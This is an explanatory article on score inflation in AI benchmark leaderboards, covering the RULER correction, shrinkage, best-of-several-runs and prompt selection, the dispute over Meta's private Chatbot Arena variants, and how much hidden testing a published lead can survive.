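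The order is unstable across the same draws. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues then gave each entry a range of positions that covers at least 80% of its results, and grouped entries into tiers so that all the ranges in a tier share at least one position. The top tier has 13 entries. They call the full report of adjusted scores, rank probabilities and tiers RULER.

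The top tier has 13 entries when the ranges cover 80% of the results, and 29 when they cover 99%. The percentages describe how often an entry leads on 268 tasks, which isn't the probability that it is truly the best.

Results from some of the 14 benchmarks in the paper show how much the adjustment varies:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
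| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest adjustments are on the two tests with only 50 tasks. On Tau2 Telecom, one model is far enough ahead that luck hardly matters.

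In 2025, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the seven small increases were luck, because each increase is the difference between two top scores, and the older one was probably inflated too. A paired comparison on the same tasks would test whether the new entry is really better than the old one.

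The 0.9 points are also the inflation relative to performance on all tasks like those in the benchmark. For someone interested only in these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks isn't luck, so the inflation is probably somewhat smaller. Wang found that run-to-run noise usually makes up most of the noise in a comparison of two models, so some inflation would remain.

### Does the correction work?

In a direct test, Xu and colleagues split each of the 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, each time picking the winner on one half and checking how it did on the other. The correction reduced the average size of the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, and from 1.96 to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified.

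The correction did not help everywhere. On the combined LiveBench test, where the leader was well ahead, it turned an overestimate of 0.2 points into an underestimate of 0.6. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it helped but still left the winner's score 3.2 points too high, down from 7.8.

In a second test, they simulated 100 benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models whose true success rates they knew. They compared the correction with three alternatives, including shrinkage by empirical Bayes, the method that Laurie Shaw used for strikers:

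| Method | Average error in the winner's score | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap with all $N$ tasks | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The right-hand column is the root mean squared error, which counts errors in both directions. The correction removed about 85% of the average error but only about a fifth of the typical error. Corrected scores are right on average, but a single score can still easily be off by a point or two.

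Shrinkage did worst of the four methods. It needs no extra correction for selection when its prior describes the true spread of capabilities, because it already lowers every high score to allow for luck. Here, though, the prior was one smooth curve for all 173 models, from very weak to very strong. The noise in each score was small compared with that spread, so shrinkage lowered the winner's score by only 0.3 points. The curve probably could not represent a dozen strong models bunched together at the top. A prior fitted to the leading group might do better.

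Shrinkage is still more useful when competitors have different amounts of data, as footballers do. It adjusts each competitor individually, whereas RULER adjusts positions on a leaderboard where everyone has taken the same tasks.

The bootstrap assumes that tasks are independent draws, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. Letting all the tasks from one project vary together raised the adjustment for first place only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but it shrank the top tier from 13 entries to four. On Tau2 Telecom, a similar change raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though the 1.05 is very rough because that test has just three groups of tasks.

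Draw size matters more on SWE-bench Verified, where much smaller draws raise the adjustment to 1.9 points. On every benchmark, the default size gave the smallest adjustment of the six tried, so RULER may understate the inflation where the leaders are nearly equal.

### Selection before publication

RULER can correct only for competition between the entries on the leaderboard. A developer may have run several versions of an entry and published only the best, and the leaderboard does not list the others.

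The simplest way to get a lucky score is to report the best of several runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of five runs is on average about 1.7 points above the agent's mean score. The gain can be much larger on short mathematics tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a finding that changing only the random seed moved scores on tests such as AIME by 5 to 15 points.

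The two kinds of selection add up. If developers report the best of five runs for each of the ten equal models in the 100-item test, the top score is the highest of 50 runs and is 8.7 points too high on average. A correction based on ten entrants would remove only about 6 of those points. Developers can avoid the problem by reporting the average of all their runs.

Choosing the best prompt is harder to judge, because one prompt can really be better than another. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. They tried about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 tasks. For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median score across these prompts. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their default ones.

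Anyone who uses the same prompt will get some of the gain from choosing a good one. The rest is luck, which comes from choosing the prompt and measuring its score on the same items. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. After a developer has narrowed the candidates to a shortlist, the paper's method repeatedly splits a separate set of items in two. One part sets each candidate's weight, and the other provides the scores. But the weights in the main experiments are nearly equal. For example, a prompt that scores 70% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 60%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which may be lower than what a user of the best prompt would get.

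### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-known dispute about hidden selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points. Their summary of the same simulation is inconsistent with this, because it gives a larger gain, about 100 points, for only ten variants.

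In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the website, objects that the gain in the simulation depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes finding a variant that is really better with picking one whose rating happened to be too high. The note also argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

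The distinction is correct and explains most of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues also isolated the luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, since the margins of error were about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this excess, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible for 3,000 votes. Luck adds much less than 50 or 100 points, but it can still move a model past several others.

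Singh and colleagues also complain, apart from the issue of luck, that a developer who can test many variants may outrank one whose models are better on average but who submits only once. LMArena replies that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows.

New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then gets 2,000 more, the excess falls to about 7 points. Leaving out the votes cast before the variant was chosen would remove the excess immediately. The website, now called Arena, still lets developers test several private variants. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release.

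### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

Let $z$ be a model's lead over a rival divided by the lead's standard error. A model that is no better than the rival has a 5% chance of a $z$ above 1.64. If a developer tried 27 such variants and their leads were independent, the chance that at least one had a $z$ above 1.64 would be $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or about 75%. The best of the 27 would need a $z$ of about 2.9 to be as convincing as a $z$ of 1.64 from a developer who tried only one.

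But variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same items, and 27 copies with identical results would give a developer nothing to choose from. If the leads of any two variants have a correlation of $r$, the chance that the best one exceeds $z$ by luck is

$$1-\operatorname{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,G}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of variants, $G$ is a standard normal variable for the luck they share, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a variable is below $x$. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen use as illustrations, 27 variants offer as much room for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation.

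The correlation has to be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. With all questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the ranking used the average of the two benchmark scores, and the correlation for that average was only 0.46. GSM8K causes 91% of the noise in the average because it has fewer questions. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects as groups raised the correlation for the average to 0.92, so it also depends on what a repeat of the test is assumed to change.

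They then checked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Of 394 leads over the next model from another developer, 391 were too small to be convincing even without any hidden testing. Small leads are expected between neighbours in a ranking of 395 models, and models further apart may differ clearly. The top model's lead had a $z$ of 2.61. It would still be convincing with about 13 to 17 hidden variants, or only eight under one of their more cautious calculations. A lead with a $z$ of 3.01 on a later version of the leaderboard would still be convincing with 27.

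The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and nobody knows how many variants the developers on this leaderboard tried. The method also assumes that a developer had a fixed set of variants before testing, so it does not cover developers who use each benchmark result to design the next variant.

### Errors that survive the correction

Neither the bootstrap nor shrinkage can detect an error that affects a model's results on every task. If the leading model was trained on the tasks, it will do well in every draw, and its advantage will look like capability under both methods. A grader that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer causes the same problem.

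Among many similar models, the one that ranks first is more likely than the others to have benefited from leaked tasks or a lenient grader, as well as from luck. Splitting the benchmark in half would not reveal the leaks or lenient grading, because the winner has the same advantage on both halves.

Training for a particular leaderboard has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions with an AI judge, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that this doesn't measure the gain on the Arena. Still, the improvement on ArenaHard would appear in every rerun and resample, and only a different kind of test would show how narrow it was.
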